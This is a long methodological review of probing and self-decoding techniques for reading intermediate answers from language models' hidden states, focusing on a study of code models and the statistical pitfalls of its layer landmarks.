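The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words, but removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states leaves little information of any kind. Removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. The part-of-speech results are much more convincing, because random removal left most of the accuracy intact, or at least far more of it than targeted removal did. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the original method with broadly the same outcome and proposes two others that should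 remove the target property more precisely.

The model may also have used a property even if removing it does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, leaving only a remnant in the final state.

The objection is weaker when the probe looks for the answer itself. Ravichander and colleagues' networks did not need tense, but a code model has to output the digit that Chen and colleagues' probe looks for. The objection still matters for timing, because the probe may find a 5 at layer 8 that later layers do not use to produce the output. Chen and colleagues accept that the probe alone cannot settle this, so they pair it with CSD.

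### The probe may read the prompt

In the simplest of Chen and colleagues' programs, a function returns its input unchanged and the program calls it with 7. The answer is the only digit in the prompt, so a probe can get every such program right by detecting which digit is there. Probe accuracy was highest on this family of programs. Programs that choose between branches have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the simplest contain only two possible return values, such as 7 and 3.

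Some design choices limit such shortcuts. Harder programs add irrelevant numbers. In one, the value 3 passes through a chain of calls whose other arguments include 8, 2, 5, 1, 9, 4, 7 and 0. Random function and variable names stop a probe from linking a name to an answer. In the loop program, 5 does not occur. But a probe that has learned to read the first number in a certain kind of call will do so just as well in programs it was not trained on, so testing it on new programs may not expose the shortcut.

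One remedy is to compare the probe with a simple predictor that uses only the prompt's surface features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. The model's accuracy on the three categories of question was 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, so the category alone was a strong clue. Probes on the hidden state did 2.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-based predictor overall and 3.0 points better in one subset, but 2.5 points worse in another. These differences are no larger than the variation between test runs. The equivalent for the code study would be to predict the answer from the digits in the prompt and the type of program. Only the probe's improvement over that predictor would be evidence of computation in the model.

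Another remedy is to compare answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe for correctness can succeed by recognising hard questions. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little beyond difficulty when the comparison was across questions. A probe could still use them to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is the same for both. Recognising difficulty therefore explained much, but not all, of the probe's apparent success.

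### The model's answer and the true answer

Arithmetic problems can show which answer a probe finds when the model is wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, addition problems such as 327 + 471 and read its state at the equals sign. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's output and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer. They chose the 800 problems so that the model got half of them wrong, and kept 30% for testing.

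In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the model's digit about 92% of the time and the true digit more than 90% of the time. The model was right in only about half the cases, so a probe that just read off its answer would have found the true digit only about half the time. Even if the better probes were right whenever the model was, they must also have found the true digit in at least 80% of the model's errors to reach 90% overall. So for most errors, both the wrong digit and the right one could be read from the model's states.

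Sun and colleagues then asked whether the probes were doing the addition. At layer 5, probes with a hidden layer could read the individual digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could predict the true sum well only at much later layers. If the digits were all a probe needed, it should have succeeded at layer 5. This is reasonable evidence that the probes weren't doing all of the addition, but the training set had only about 560 sums. A probe might fail to learn addition from so few examples at layer 5 but learn it more easily at a later layer, once the model had put the numbers into a more convenient form. Sun and colleagues think the probes more likely refine partial, noisy information about the right answer than read a clean copy of it from the model.

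The choice of probe also mattered. One version, which Sun and colleagues call linear, predicts a single number and rounds it:

ŷ = w · h + b

It failed at every layer. Another projects the state onto a plane and reads the digit from an angle, like the hand of a clock:

ŷ = (10 / 2π) · atan2( w₁ · h, w₂ · h )

This worked about as well as the probe with a hidden layer, and so did logistic regression, which Chen and colleagues use. The digits apparently lie around a circle, so no single direction runs from 0 to 9. A probe may fail only because it has the wrong shape, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

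These results differ from Rana's, where states gathered around the answer the model gave and identified the true answer less often. But Rana built the centroids from the model's own answers, while Sun and colleagues trained separate probes on the true answers. The tasks also differ. A sum contains everything needed to work out the right answer, but a question about someone's citizenship does not, so a model that never learned the fact has no true answer for a probe to find.

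When the probe that predicts the model's answer disagrees with the probe that predicts the true answer, the model is probably wrong, so comparing the two can detect errors. Most of these error detectors were right over 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on bare sums also detected errors in written-out solutions to word problems with over 80% accuracy.

### Do hidden states hold more than the output?

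Results like these have encouraged the broader claim that language models contain information missing from their answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) makes this claim about economic statistics. Linear models trained on hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often gave better estimates than the language models' written answers. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and especially for less common statistics.

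Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, made a similar claim for multiple-choice questions. They ran 50 questions with each possible answer and, for each question, subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction for correctness. To answer a new question, they picked the option whose state lay furthest along that direction. The method worked best at layers around 65% to 70% of the model's depth.

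Compared with picking the option the model gave the highest probability, this raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 41.0% to 61.1% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 44.4% to 66.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy across five models rose from 28.7–39.5% to 72.1–81.2%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses.

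This comparison favours the hidden states, because their readout was trained on 50 labelled questions, while the model's probabilities were not fitted to any labels. The direction was also specific to the benchmark. A direction found on ARC-Challenge worked on related school subjects but not on TruthfulQA, and the directions for different benchmarks were nearly at right angles to each other. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several kinds of correctness, but the directions could also reflect incidental differences between right and wrong answers in each benchmark.

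A probe's large lead over a model's answers can shrink in a fairer comparison that uses the model's output scores. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, always answered yes, so its accuracy was 0.500, while the probe scored 0.964. But the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" scored 0.887, so the output mostly contained the right information, and the model was using the wrong cut-off to turn it into an answer. With 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.989, the gap 0.980 and the answer 0.943.

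*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures what hidden states add to a predictor that uses information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the predictor was already close to perfect without them. The hidden states added far less information than a comparison with the model's answer alone would suggest.

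The advantage can still be large for some targets. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier on hidden states and on the model's confidence in its answer, to predict whether a question can be answered. Across four models, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.56 to 0.67 using confidence and 0.97 to 0.99 using hidden states. Even here the inputs were unequal, because one classifier received two confidence figures and the other received a whole hidden state. Whether a question has an answer is a property of the prompt, so a probe may be able to detect it even if the model hasn't worked out any answer.

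## What does it show when a model decodes its own hidden state?

A probe can recover information that the model never uses. Self-decoding avoids this problem, because a correct answer shows that the model's own layers can produce it from the hidden state. But the researcher has to copy the state into a different prompt, and the choice of prompt affects the result.

### From locating information to reading it

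Researchers call this kind of copying activation patching. They first used it mainly to locate information, by replacing one state and checking whether the output changed. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used it to read what a state encodes. They copy a hidden state from a source prompt over the state at a chosen position and layer of a target prompt. For example, the state of a country's name can replace the state of X in the target prompt "The capital of X is", and the continuation shows whether the model can get the capital from it. The logit lens is a special case in which the state goes straight to the last layer.

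Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the model's next-token prediction using a target prompt that shows a few arbitrary tokens twice each, with an arrow between the two copies. They put the transferred state at the end, where a model that continues the pattern should write out the token the state stands for. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched the final top token more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens at every layer from the tenth upwards. All three methods did poorly in the first ten layers.

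They also compared self-decoding with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact and common knowledge in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Self-decoding was significantly more accurate on six of them and worse on one. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, self-decoding scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the test conditions favoured self-decoding. It was marked correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens for any choice of target layer. Only one prediction from the probe was scored, and half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe combined.

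Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, asked the model to describe a hidden state in words. Their prompt asks the model to repeat or summarise a placeholder message, and the hidden state replaces the placeholder. They tested this on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with descriptions of text-based game worlds, where the model had to choose which of two conditions an object was in. Accuracy was 60% to 80%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. This was about the same as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

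A model that describes a state freely, rather than choosing between two options, can add details that the state does not contain. If a state stands for Mount Everest, the model may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, and the part about tourism may come from what the model tends to write rather than from the state. Chen, Vondrick and Mao therefore score each word by its probability with the state in place minus its probability without it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that familiar associations can still override what the transferred state contains, and describes a method from the same year that adjusts the model's scores to counter this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses SelfIE as the untrained baseline for models that learn to describe their own states.

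### Context-stripped decoding on the loop program

A one-digit answer leaves no room for the model to ramble, which makes the code study's version of self-decoding easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues based CSD on Patchscopes. In the loop example, the full prompt is the program followed by this line:

```
# The value of result is "
```

The target prompt is that line alone. To read layer 18 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 27, the researcher takes these steps:

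1. Run the full prompt and save the last position's hidden state after layer 18.
2. Run the bare line, and replace its last position's state after layer 18 with the saved one.
3. Run layers 19 to 27, the normalisation and the unembedding. Attention can look back at the words of the bare line but not at the program.
4. Subtract the scores that the bare line produces without any replacement.
5. Compare the ten digits. If 5 has the highest remaining score, CSD is correct at layer 18.

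In symbols, with z for the scores before the softmax:

CSD(l) = softmax( z_patched(l) − z_bare )

A full trajectory takes 28 patched runs for each program, one per layer, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. The bare line's own scores don't depend on the layer, so they need only one run.

CSD has no training stage, so unlike a probe, it cannot learn shortcuts from labelled answers. But the remaining layers can do some of the computation. If the state after layer 8 held the starting values and the number of passes, the 19 layers above it might run the loop. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that computation after the transfer can add information that the state did not contain. A correct reading at layer 8 therefore shows that the model can reach 5 from that state without the program, but not that it had already reached 5 by that layer.

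### Why the bare prompt's scores matter

Even when given only the bare line, a model is biased towards some digits. In the code study, Chen and colleagues found that this bias favoured some digits over others by a factor of about fifteen. Without a correction, a favoured digit could score highest at many layers even if the transferred state contained no information about it.

The invented scores below show the effect for three digits. With the bare line, 1 scores 2.7 points higher than 5, which makes it about 15 times as probable. The transferred state raises the score for 5 much more than the other two, but 5 still scores below 1.

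| Digit | Score from the bare line | Score with the state inserted | Probability before subtraction | Score after subtraction | Probability after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 64% | 0.8 | 13% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 12% | 0.8 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 24% | 2.5 | 73% |

Subtraction changes the reading from 1 to 5. CSD therefore picks the digit whose probability the state increased by the largest factor, which may not be the digit the model would write.

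This subtraction works well as long as the patched run still contains the bare line's preference. In early layers it probably does, because most of the layers that produce the preference have yet to run. Near the top, the transferred state replaces one in which the preference had already formed, so the subtraction removes a preference that is no longer there. No layers remain after layer 27, so the patched scores are the same as the full prompt's own scores. If the third column of the table came from this layer, for a program whose answer is 1, the model would correctly output 1 but CSD would give 5.

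This may explain an odd result in the revised study. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered correctly although the probe and CSD had never agreed on the right digit, CSD at the final layer gave the right digit only 28.4% of the time. If the procedure ran as Chen and colleagues describe it, the subtraction must have changed the reading, because the missing program text can't matter at the final layer, where no attention step remains that could use it. CSD's late-layer readings therefore need more caution than its middle-layer ones, at least for digits that the bare line favours.

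### Does the transfer itself distort the reading?

Chen and colleagues checked this by leaving the state in place, running the full prompt and blocking attention to the program from a given layer on. The state kept its position and surrounding text but received no more information from the program. The results correlated at 0.978 with CSD's. In another check, they replaced the bare line with three other prompts, and the correlation was 0.971. The two prompts in a transfer also differ in length, so the state moves to a different position in the text. Chen and colleagues did not adjust for this and report that it did no harm.

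These results are strong evidence against CSD depending on one particular line of text or on the act of copying. But a correlation shows only that two sets of results rise and fall together. It could still be close to 1 if one method were consistently less accurate than the other or found the answer a few layers later. Both checks also remove the program, so neither tests what is lost by removing it.

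The study's first version includes a test closer to what the model would write. Chen and colleagues moved hidden states into a neutral prompt about the value of x and counted how often the model output the right digit. They took states from the first layer where the probe and CSD were both correct, and from layers before and after it. The model was right for about 20% to 44% of programs at that first layer, depending on the program family, compared with 3% to 18% two to eight layers earlier and 27% to 51% two to four layers later. Part of the rise follows from how the layer was chosen, since at least one of the two readings had failed at every earlier layer. Even at that first layer, where CSD was always correct, the model usually didn't write the right digit after the transfer, so a correct CSD reading is easier to get than a correct output.

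### What a failed reading can mean

A wrong CSD reading may mean that the model has not worked out the answer, but there are other explanations. One is that the model would have looked back at the program for the answer, and the first version of the study has evidence of this. It examined programs in which the probe had found the answer but the probe and CSD never agreed on it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still answered 41.1% of these correctly when the program only passed a value along, so that the answer could be copied from the prompt. It answered 10.6% correctly, about what guessing would give, on nested function calls, where the model usually has to calculate the answer.

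*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also notes that inserting a foreign state can push a model into internal conditions unlike those in training. This is most likely to matter for states from early layers, which still mostly represent their own token and have many layers of unfamiliar context to pass through. Early states can still be readable if the model is prompted to describe what they contain. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked Vicuna 13B to describe the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state from the first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, the state from layer 4 a royal title, and the state from layer 6 Diana herself. CSD, however, prompts the model only for the final value.

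Late layers have the opposite problem, because few layers remain to turn the state into an answer. Only one remains after layer 26, compared with 19 after layer 8. The test therefore differs by depth, and near the top it is little more than a logit lens with a subtraction. When self-decoding was compared with probes on GPT-J, it did worse almost only in later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think late states have shifted towards the next token, which makes other facts harder for the model to retrieve. That should be less of a problem for CSD, because the digit it looks for is the next token.

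Finally, transferring hidden states may work less well in some models than in others. In the first version, CSD was right for at most 17% to 20% of arithmetic and nested-call programs in Llama-2 and CodeLlama, compared with 35% to 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, although the probes worked normally in all three. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the Llama models' weaker understanding of code, but less reliable transfers in those models would produce the same gap. Comparing CSD with blocked attention in each model separately would help distinguish these explanations.

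### A linear stand-in for the remaining layers

Running the remaining layers for every state is slow, and the result depends on the target prompt. The Jacobian lens avoids both problems by replacing those layers with a single matrix. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, notes that the lens works best between the first third of the network and the final layers.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the final hidden state changes when one number in the state at layer l changes slightly. For states of 4,096 numbers, the table has about 16.8 million entries. The slopes differ from prompt to prompt, so researchers average them over many prompts and positions, including the effects on later positions in the text. With J(l) for this average, the lens computes

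softmax( U · norm( J(l) · h(l) ) )

Fitting J(l) requires unlabelled text but no target answers. A tuned lens learns to predict the model's next token, whereas the Jacobian lens identifies tokens that a state makes the model generally more likely to write, now or later. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from the state's role in a particular context.

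The approximation is rough. Suppose a later layer squares a number. At 3, the slope is 6, so moving to 3.1 adds about 0.6. But the lens multiplies the whole state by the slope, which gives 18, while the layer's real output is 9. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects. If the slope is 6 in half of the prompts and −6 in the other half, the average is 0, and the lens shows no effect even though every prompt has a large one.

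Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives this averaging. They point out that an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of the individual ones. For a direction v in the hidden state, they show that the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

response(v) = a(v) · ρ_position(v) · ρ_context(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions and across different texts. A direction with a large effect of 20 but consistencies of 0.5 and 0.2 gets a response of 2. A direction with an effect of 5 and two consistencies of 0.9 gets about 4. Information such as a document's topic scores well because it matters in much the same way for many tokens. A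 feature such as the type of the current word changes too quickly to score well.

In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the lens's leading directions were more consistent than random ones on held-out text. This matters for reading provisional answers mainly because the lens can miss information that the model uses differently in different contexts. The number 4 from the loop program, for example, can be a final answer in one program and a value to increase in another. A blank reading from the Jacobian lens is therefore weak evidence that the remaining layers could not use the state.

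### Can the lens find where to probe?

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models reasoned in writing about how to move through small mazes. They used the Jacobian lens to choose the tokens in that reasoning where a probe could best read the intended move.

They collected several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and its translations, and at each position added up the probabilities that the lens gave these tokens. The logarithm of this sum is the position's loudness. To get a label for the probe, they cut the reasoning off at that position and made the model choose among up, down, left and right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

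Probes trained on random positions give the fairest comparison, because loudness plays no part in their training. The table gives the accuracy of these linear probes on three sets of positions from new reasoning texts.

| Model | Loudest by Jacobian lens | Loudest by logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |

Loud positions were easier to read in both models, though in Qwen the Jacobian lens was barely better than the logit lens at finding them. Accuracy still rose with the Jacobian lens's loudness after Dimofte and colleagues removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the trend does not come only from places where the model writes "left" or "right". The logit lens's trend in GPT-OSS-20B disappeared after this removal. Loudness for words about the maze's layout did not predict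 how well a probe could read the direction, so the measure does not just pick out positions that are informative about everything.

The labels in this test come from the model's own forced answers. In a second test, Dimofte and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, which they could check on the map. In GPT-OSS-20B, the accuracy of linear probes trained on loud positions rose from 60% in the quietest tenth of positions to 91% in the loudest tenth (guessing would give 50%). But the side the goal is on correlates with the next move, so these probes may partly detect the model's plan.

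Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, loudness peaked at layer 15, where a probe on loud positions scored 80.0%, but layer 17 reached 81.8%. Accuracy barely changed from layer 11 to layer 20, so taking a middle layer would have worked about as well. The study covers only one kind of task. Its attempt to repeat the test with the maze's layout was inconclusive because the probes could hardly read the layout anywhere.

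In the maze task, the lens by itself mostly failed to identify the model's intended move. At the loudest layers, the direction it rated highest was correct only 26.6% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% in Qwen. A position can be loud because the lens gives similar probabilities to "left", "right", "up" and "down", which shows that the model is processing directions but not which one it favours. Identifying the move required a trained probe. Anthropic's example of "nine" followed by "seven" shows that the lens can sometimes read a specific value, but a single example gives no success rate.

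## What happens when both readings are taken from the same state?

Probing and self-decoding fail in different ways, so Chen and colleagues took both readings from every state to check each against the other. The probe usually gave the correct answer many layers before CSD did. They interpret this gap as a stage in the model's processing, but part of the gap comes from how they defined and measured it.

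### The programs and the models

Their benchmark, CUE-Bench, has six families of short Python programs, each with three settings that change its difficulty or form:

| Family | What the model has to do | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Value passing | Follow a digit that passes through the program unchanged | Construct, levels (1–3), irrelevant inputs (0–2) |
| Arithmetic | Work out a result in several steps | Structure, steps (2–4), operators |
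| Branches | Find which branch runs | Type of branching, number of branches (1–3), type of condition |
| Nested calls | Follow a value that changes in each function | Type of change, levels (1–3), irrelevant inputs (0–2) |
| Loops | Carry out every pass of a loop | Loop body, passes (2–4), starting value |
| Unrolled loops | Do the same calculation, written line by line | Same as for loops |

Each setting has three levels, so each family has 27 combinations. Each combination has 150 programs, which makes 4,050 programs per family and 24,300 in the benchmark.

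Two pairs of families allow closer comparisons. Value passing and nested calls have similar structures, but only nested calls change the value as they pass it along. Loops and unrolled loops do the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so any difference between them comes from how the program is written.

The 16 models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 24 to 48 layers. Thirteen belong to the Qwen family, and the others are DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B. All have openly available weights, and Chen and colleagues used them without further training.

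The number of programs behind the results may be smaller than 24,300. The study's first version describes setting aside a fifth of the programs for testing, and the counts in its outcome tables are all multiples of five. By design, there should be 1,350 nested-call programs at each depth, but the tables list 1,425 at one depth and 1,305 at another. This would happen if Chen and colleagues had tested a random fifth of the programs, about 810 per family, and multiplied the counts by five. The percentages would stay the same, but they would be less precise than if all 24,300 programs had been tested.

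### Two landmarks and the gap between them

For each program, Chen and colleagues record two layers:

P = the first layer where the probe gives the right digit

J = the first layer where the probe and CSD both give the right digit

They use P, the first layer where the probe is correct, to mark availability, and J, the first layer where the probe and CSD are both correct, to mark readiness. They call the interval from P to J "brewing", and its length is J − P. In the invented readings for the loop program, model A's probe first gives the correct answer, 5, at layer 8, and the probe and CSD first both give 5 at layer 18, so brewing lasts 10 layers.

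Both landmarks mark only the first layer at which a reading succeeds. Model B therefore still counts as reaching J at layer 13, even though CSD has switched to 6 by layer 23 and the final output is wrong.

The first version gives these figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with layers numbered from 0 to 27:

| Family | P, mean | P, median | J, mean | J, median | Gap, mean | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
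| Value passing | 2.1 | 1 | 15.5 | 21 | 13.7 | 18 |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 1 | 13.1 | 15 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Branches | 4.6 | 1 | 15.7 | 19 | 11.4 | 11 |
| Nested calls | 5.0 | 2 | 14.4 | 19 | 10.2 | 9 |
| Loops | 2.9 | 0 | 12.0 | 14 | 9.7 | 7 |
| Unrolled loops | 4.2 | 1 | 13.6 | 19 | 9.8 | 8 |

Averaged over the families, P comes at 14% of the depth and J at 50%. The mean gap between them is 10.7 layers, or 38% of the depth. This is slightly larger than the 36-point difference between those averages because it covers only programs that have both landmarks, and P tends to come earlier in those. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranges from 24% to 42% of the depth.

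### Does availability come before readiness?

J can't come before P, because the probe is right at every layer where both readings are right. The gap therefore can't be negative for any model, so finding that J follows P in every family and every model is not evidence that answers become available before the model can use them.

The definition also hides cases where CSD gives the right answer before the probe does. Suppose CSD first gives the right digit at layer 12 and the probe at layer 15, and both are right at layer 15. P and J are then both 15, so the gap is zero. The answer seems to have become available and usable at the same layer, although the model's own layers could decode it three layers before the probe could.

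A fairer test compares the probe's first success with CSD's first success, without requiring them to agree. Chen and colleagues report that the probe was correct no later than CSD in 74.2% of samples. This result is evidence about the order because it could have come out differently. However, the 74.2% includes ties, and about a quarter of samples don't fit the claimed order.

It is also close to what luck could produce. Suppose that neither reading improves with depth. At every layer, the probe is right with probability p and CSD with probability q, independently of each other and of earlier layers. The chance that the probe's first success comes no later than CSD's is

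p / (p + q − pq)

Guessing among ten digits gives q = 10%. Chen and colleagues report average probe accuracies as low as 20% in early layers. With these values, the formula gives 71%. A result of 74.2% could therefore simply reflect more accurate guessing by the probe, for instance because it learned in training which digits are common.

There is also some evidence that a state can influence a model's output in the right way before any of the tested readouts can find the answer in it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden state to make it perform a task. In ten combinations of model and task, the vectors steered the output but the logit lens could not find the answer in early layers. A probe with a hidden layer found it in five of these, and no decoder found it in the other five. This is not a direct counterexample to the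 order in the code study, because a vector that specifies a task need not contain the answer.

### How early would a lucky first success come?

Taking the first correct layer favours early results. A probe gets one attempt at every layer, and a single success sets P permanently, even if the next ten readings are wrong. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of succeeding, the first success comes on the fifth attempt on average:

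1 / 0.2 = 5

The fifth attempt is layer 4, since numbering starts at 0, and the reported mean for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is 3.9. Guessing with a 20% chance of success at each layer would also give almost every program a P. The chance of 28 failures in a row is 0.8²⁸, or 0.2%. Even a probe with a 10% chance of success would fail at every layer for only 5% of programs, and the real probes did so for 2.7%. The finding that nearly every answer becomes "available" at some layer is therefore not very informative.

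The reported medians don't fit this model. A constant 20% chance would put the median at layer 3, but they are between 0 and 2. The median of 0 for loops means that the probe was right at the first layer for at least half of the programs in which it was ever right. By then, only one layer could have moved information from the program to the last position of the prompt.

Simple relations between the prompt and the answer, like the shortcut in the loop program, may explain many of these early successes. A probe can use these relations as soon as the first layer copies the relevant numbers to the last position.

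A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained small transformers to read a whole number digit by digit and write the next number in its Collatz sequence (half the number if it is even, three times the number plus one if it is odd). A linear probe recovered the number's remainder after division by small values perfectly from the trained network, but also from a network with random weights and from the input digits themselves. The last few digits determine these remainders, so the network does not need to compute them. Only features that combine several digits, such as the first digit of the result, were easier to read from the trained network.

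Gomezjurado Gonzalez concludes that probes on digit tasks need both a random network and the raw input as baselines. For the code study, a random-weights version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would be a useful baseline. If probes on that version were also right for half of the loop programs at layer 0, P would mark how soon the prompt's digits reach the last position and would be weak evidence of when the model has an answer.

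Chen and colleagues defend P in two ways. They note that the probe's probability for the right digit starts near 10% in the earliest layers and is clearly higher by the mean P. They also estimate the landmarks' precision by resampling the programs 10,000 times. For arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, the gap is 11.1 layers, with a 95% interval of 10.3 to 11.9.

The first point rules out pure guessing on average. But a probe that has learned common answers or arithmetic shortcuts will also give the right digit more than 10% of the time. The intervals show how much the average gap would vary with a different sample of programs. They don't account for a bias that affects every sample, such as counting the first success and ignoring later failures.

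### Could luck explain the whole gap?

J has the same bias as P, but in J it shortens the gap. If CSD is right by luck at layer 6 and the probe is also right there, J is 6 even if CSD doesn't become reliable until layer 20. The bias in P lengthens the gap, so the net effect depends on how often each reading is right by luck.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the probe is right 60% of the time at every layer and CSD only guesses, with a 10% chance of success. Both are then right at 6% of layers. If all readings are independent, the results over 28 layers are as follows:

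- The probe's first success comes on average between layers 0 and 1.
- For 82% of programs, both readings are right at one or more layers.
- Among those programs, the first joint success comes at about layer 10 on average, with a median of 8.
- The mean gap is about 9 layers.

In this calculation, CSD reads nothing from the hidden state, but the gap is still close to the reported 10.7 layers. The mean gap alone therefore can't show that a brewing stage exists.

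The medians of J are better evidence. Pure guessing would put the median at layer 8, but in the six families it lies between layers 14 and 21, so something other than guessing must make correct CSD readings more common in the second half of the network. The median is also later than the mean in every family, which suggests that many programs become readable late, while a smaller number of very early successes, some of them probably lucky guesses, pull the mean down.

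When Chen and colleagues required two consecutive correct layers instead of one, 83.9% of the joint landmarks remained, and with three, 74.6% remained. The gap stayed at about ten layers. If all the joint successes in the calculation above were independent guesses, only about 11% of the landmarks would meet the two-layer requirement, and fewer than 1% would meet the three-layer one. Independent guessing therefore can't explain most of the landmarks.

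However, the readings at neighbouring layers are not independent. Each layer adds to the previous state and leaves most of it in place, so a misleading feature at layer 5 will usually still be there at layer 6. The probes at the two layers are separate classifiers, but they were trained on the same programs and answers, so they are likely to pick up the same shortcuts. CSD uses the same bare line at every layer, so any preference that the subtraction fails to remove can also persist.

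Requiring consecutive correct readings filters out isolated lucky guesses, but not repeated ones. In an extreme case, the probe might predict 4 for every program in the first eight layers. Each program with the answer 4 would then have eight correct readings in a row and pass the three-layer test, although the probe had learned nothing about that program.

A better control would pick, for each program, a wrong digit that is about as common as the right one among that family's answers, and look for the first layer where both readings give it. This would preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers and the readouts' biases toward particular digits. If joint landmarks for the right digit were much more common, or came at clearly different depths, luck could not account for the difference. Some wrong digits are intermediate values of the calculation, so the control would work best with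 digits that never occur while the program runs.

### Does a longer gap mean more work?

According to the first version, the network does its core work between P and J. If so, programs that require more work should usually have longer gaps between the two, but the results don't show this.

Value passing has the longest mean gap (13.7 layers), although these programs require no arithmetic. The gap stays between 13.1 and 14.2 layers whether the digit passes through one level or three, and with or without irrelevant numbers. The probe can find the digit early because it is in the prompt. CSD may not find it until a later layer copies it to the last position as the answer, so the gap could span many layers without any calculation.

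Arithmetic has the shortest mean gap (9.2 layers), but the first version warns against concluding that the model solves these programs faster. The gap exists only for programs that reach J. Among programs in which the probe found the answer, 84.7% of the value-passing ones reach J, compared with only 61.8% of the arithmetic ones. Programs that take too long never reach J and are left out of the average, so the arithmetic programs that remain are probably the easier ones.

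The same selection can hide a difference between two ways of writing the same program. Loops and unrolled loops have almost the same mean gap (9.7 and 9.8 layers), but 66.6% of the loops reach J, compared with 54.7% of the unrolled versions.

With one level of nested calls, 78% of programs reach J, at about layer 17 on average. With three levels, only 40% do, and the average J comes earlier, at about layer 12. This is probably because most of the late, real successes have disappeared, so lucky early ones make up more of what is left. It would be odd if the model could use the answer sooner in the harder programs.

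The final outputs support this explanation. With three levels, only 2.5% of programs have both readings right at some layer and a correct final output. That is about one in sixteen of the programs that reach J, no better than guessing. In the other programs that reach J, later layers may have overwritten correct answers, as Chen and colleagues assume. But if many of the joint successes were lucky, those programs had no usable answer to overwrite.

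These problems also affect the comparison between models. The average gap is 29% of the depth in the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, 39% in the next size up, and 34% in the largest. Llama-2-7B has a gap of only 26%, but it has one of the earliest P landmarks and gives the right answer much less often than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its short gap may come partly from selection, since fewer of its programs reach J.

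The first version calls the gap a stable "scaffold" that stays about the same size as models become more capable. A range from 24% to 42% isn't very narrow, and the guessing calculation shows that readers with similar error rates can produce similar gaps without any shared internal process. The revision claims only that the gap recurs across the families and models tested.

### A trained reader against an untrained one

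The comparison between the probe and CSD is also unequal because the probe was trained on labelled programs of the same family, whereas CSD is untrained and depends on how the remaining layers handle a state in an unfamiliar prompt. If the probe first succeeds at layer 4 and CSD at layer 14, the hidden state may have changed in between, or CSD may be worse at reading early states.

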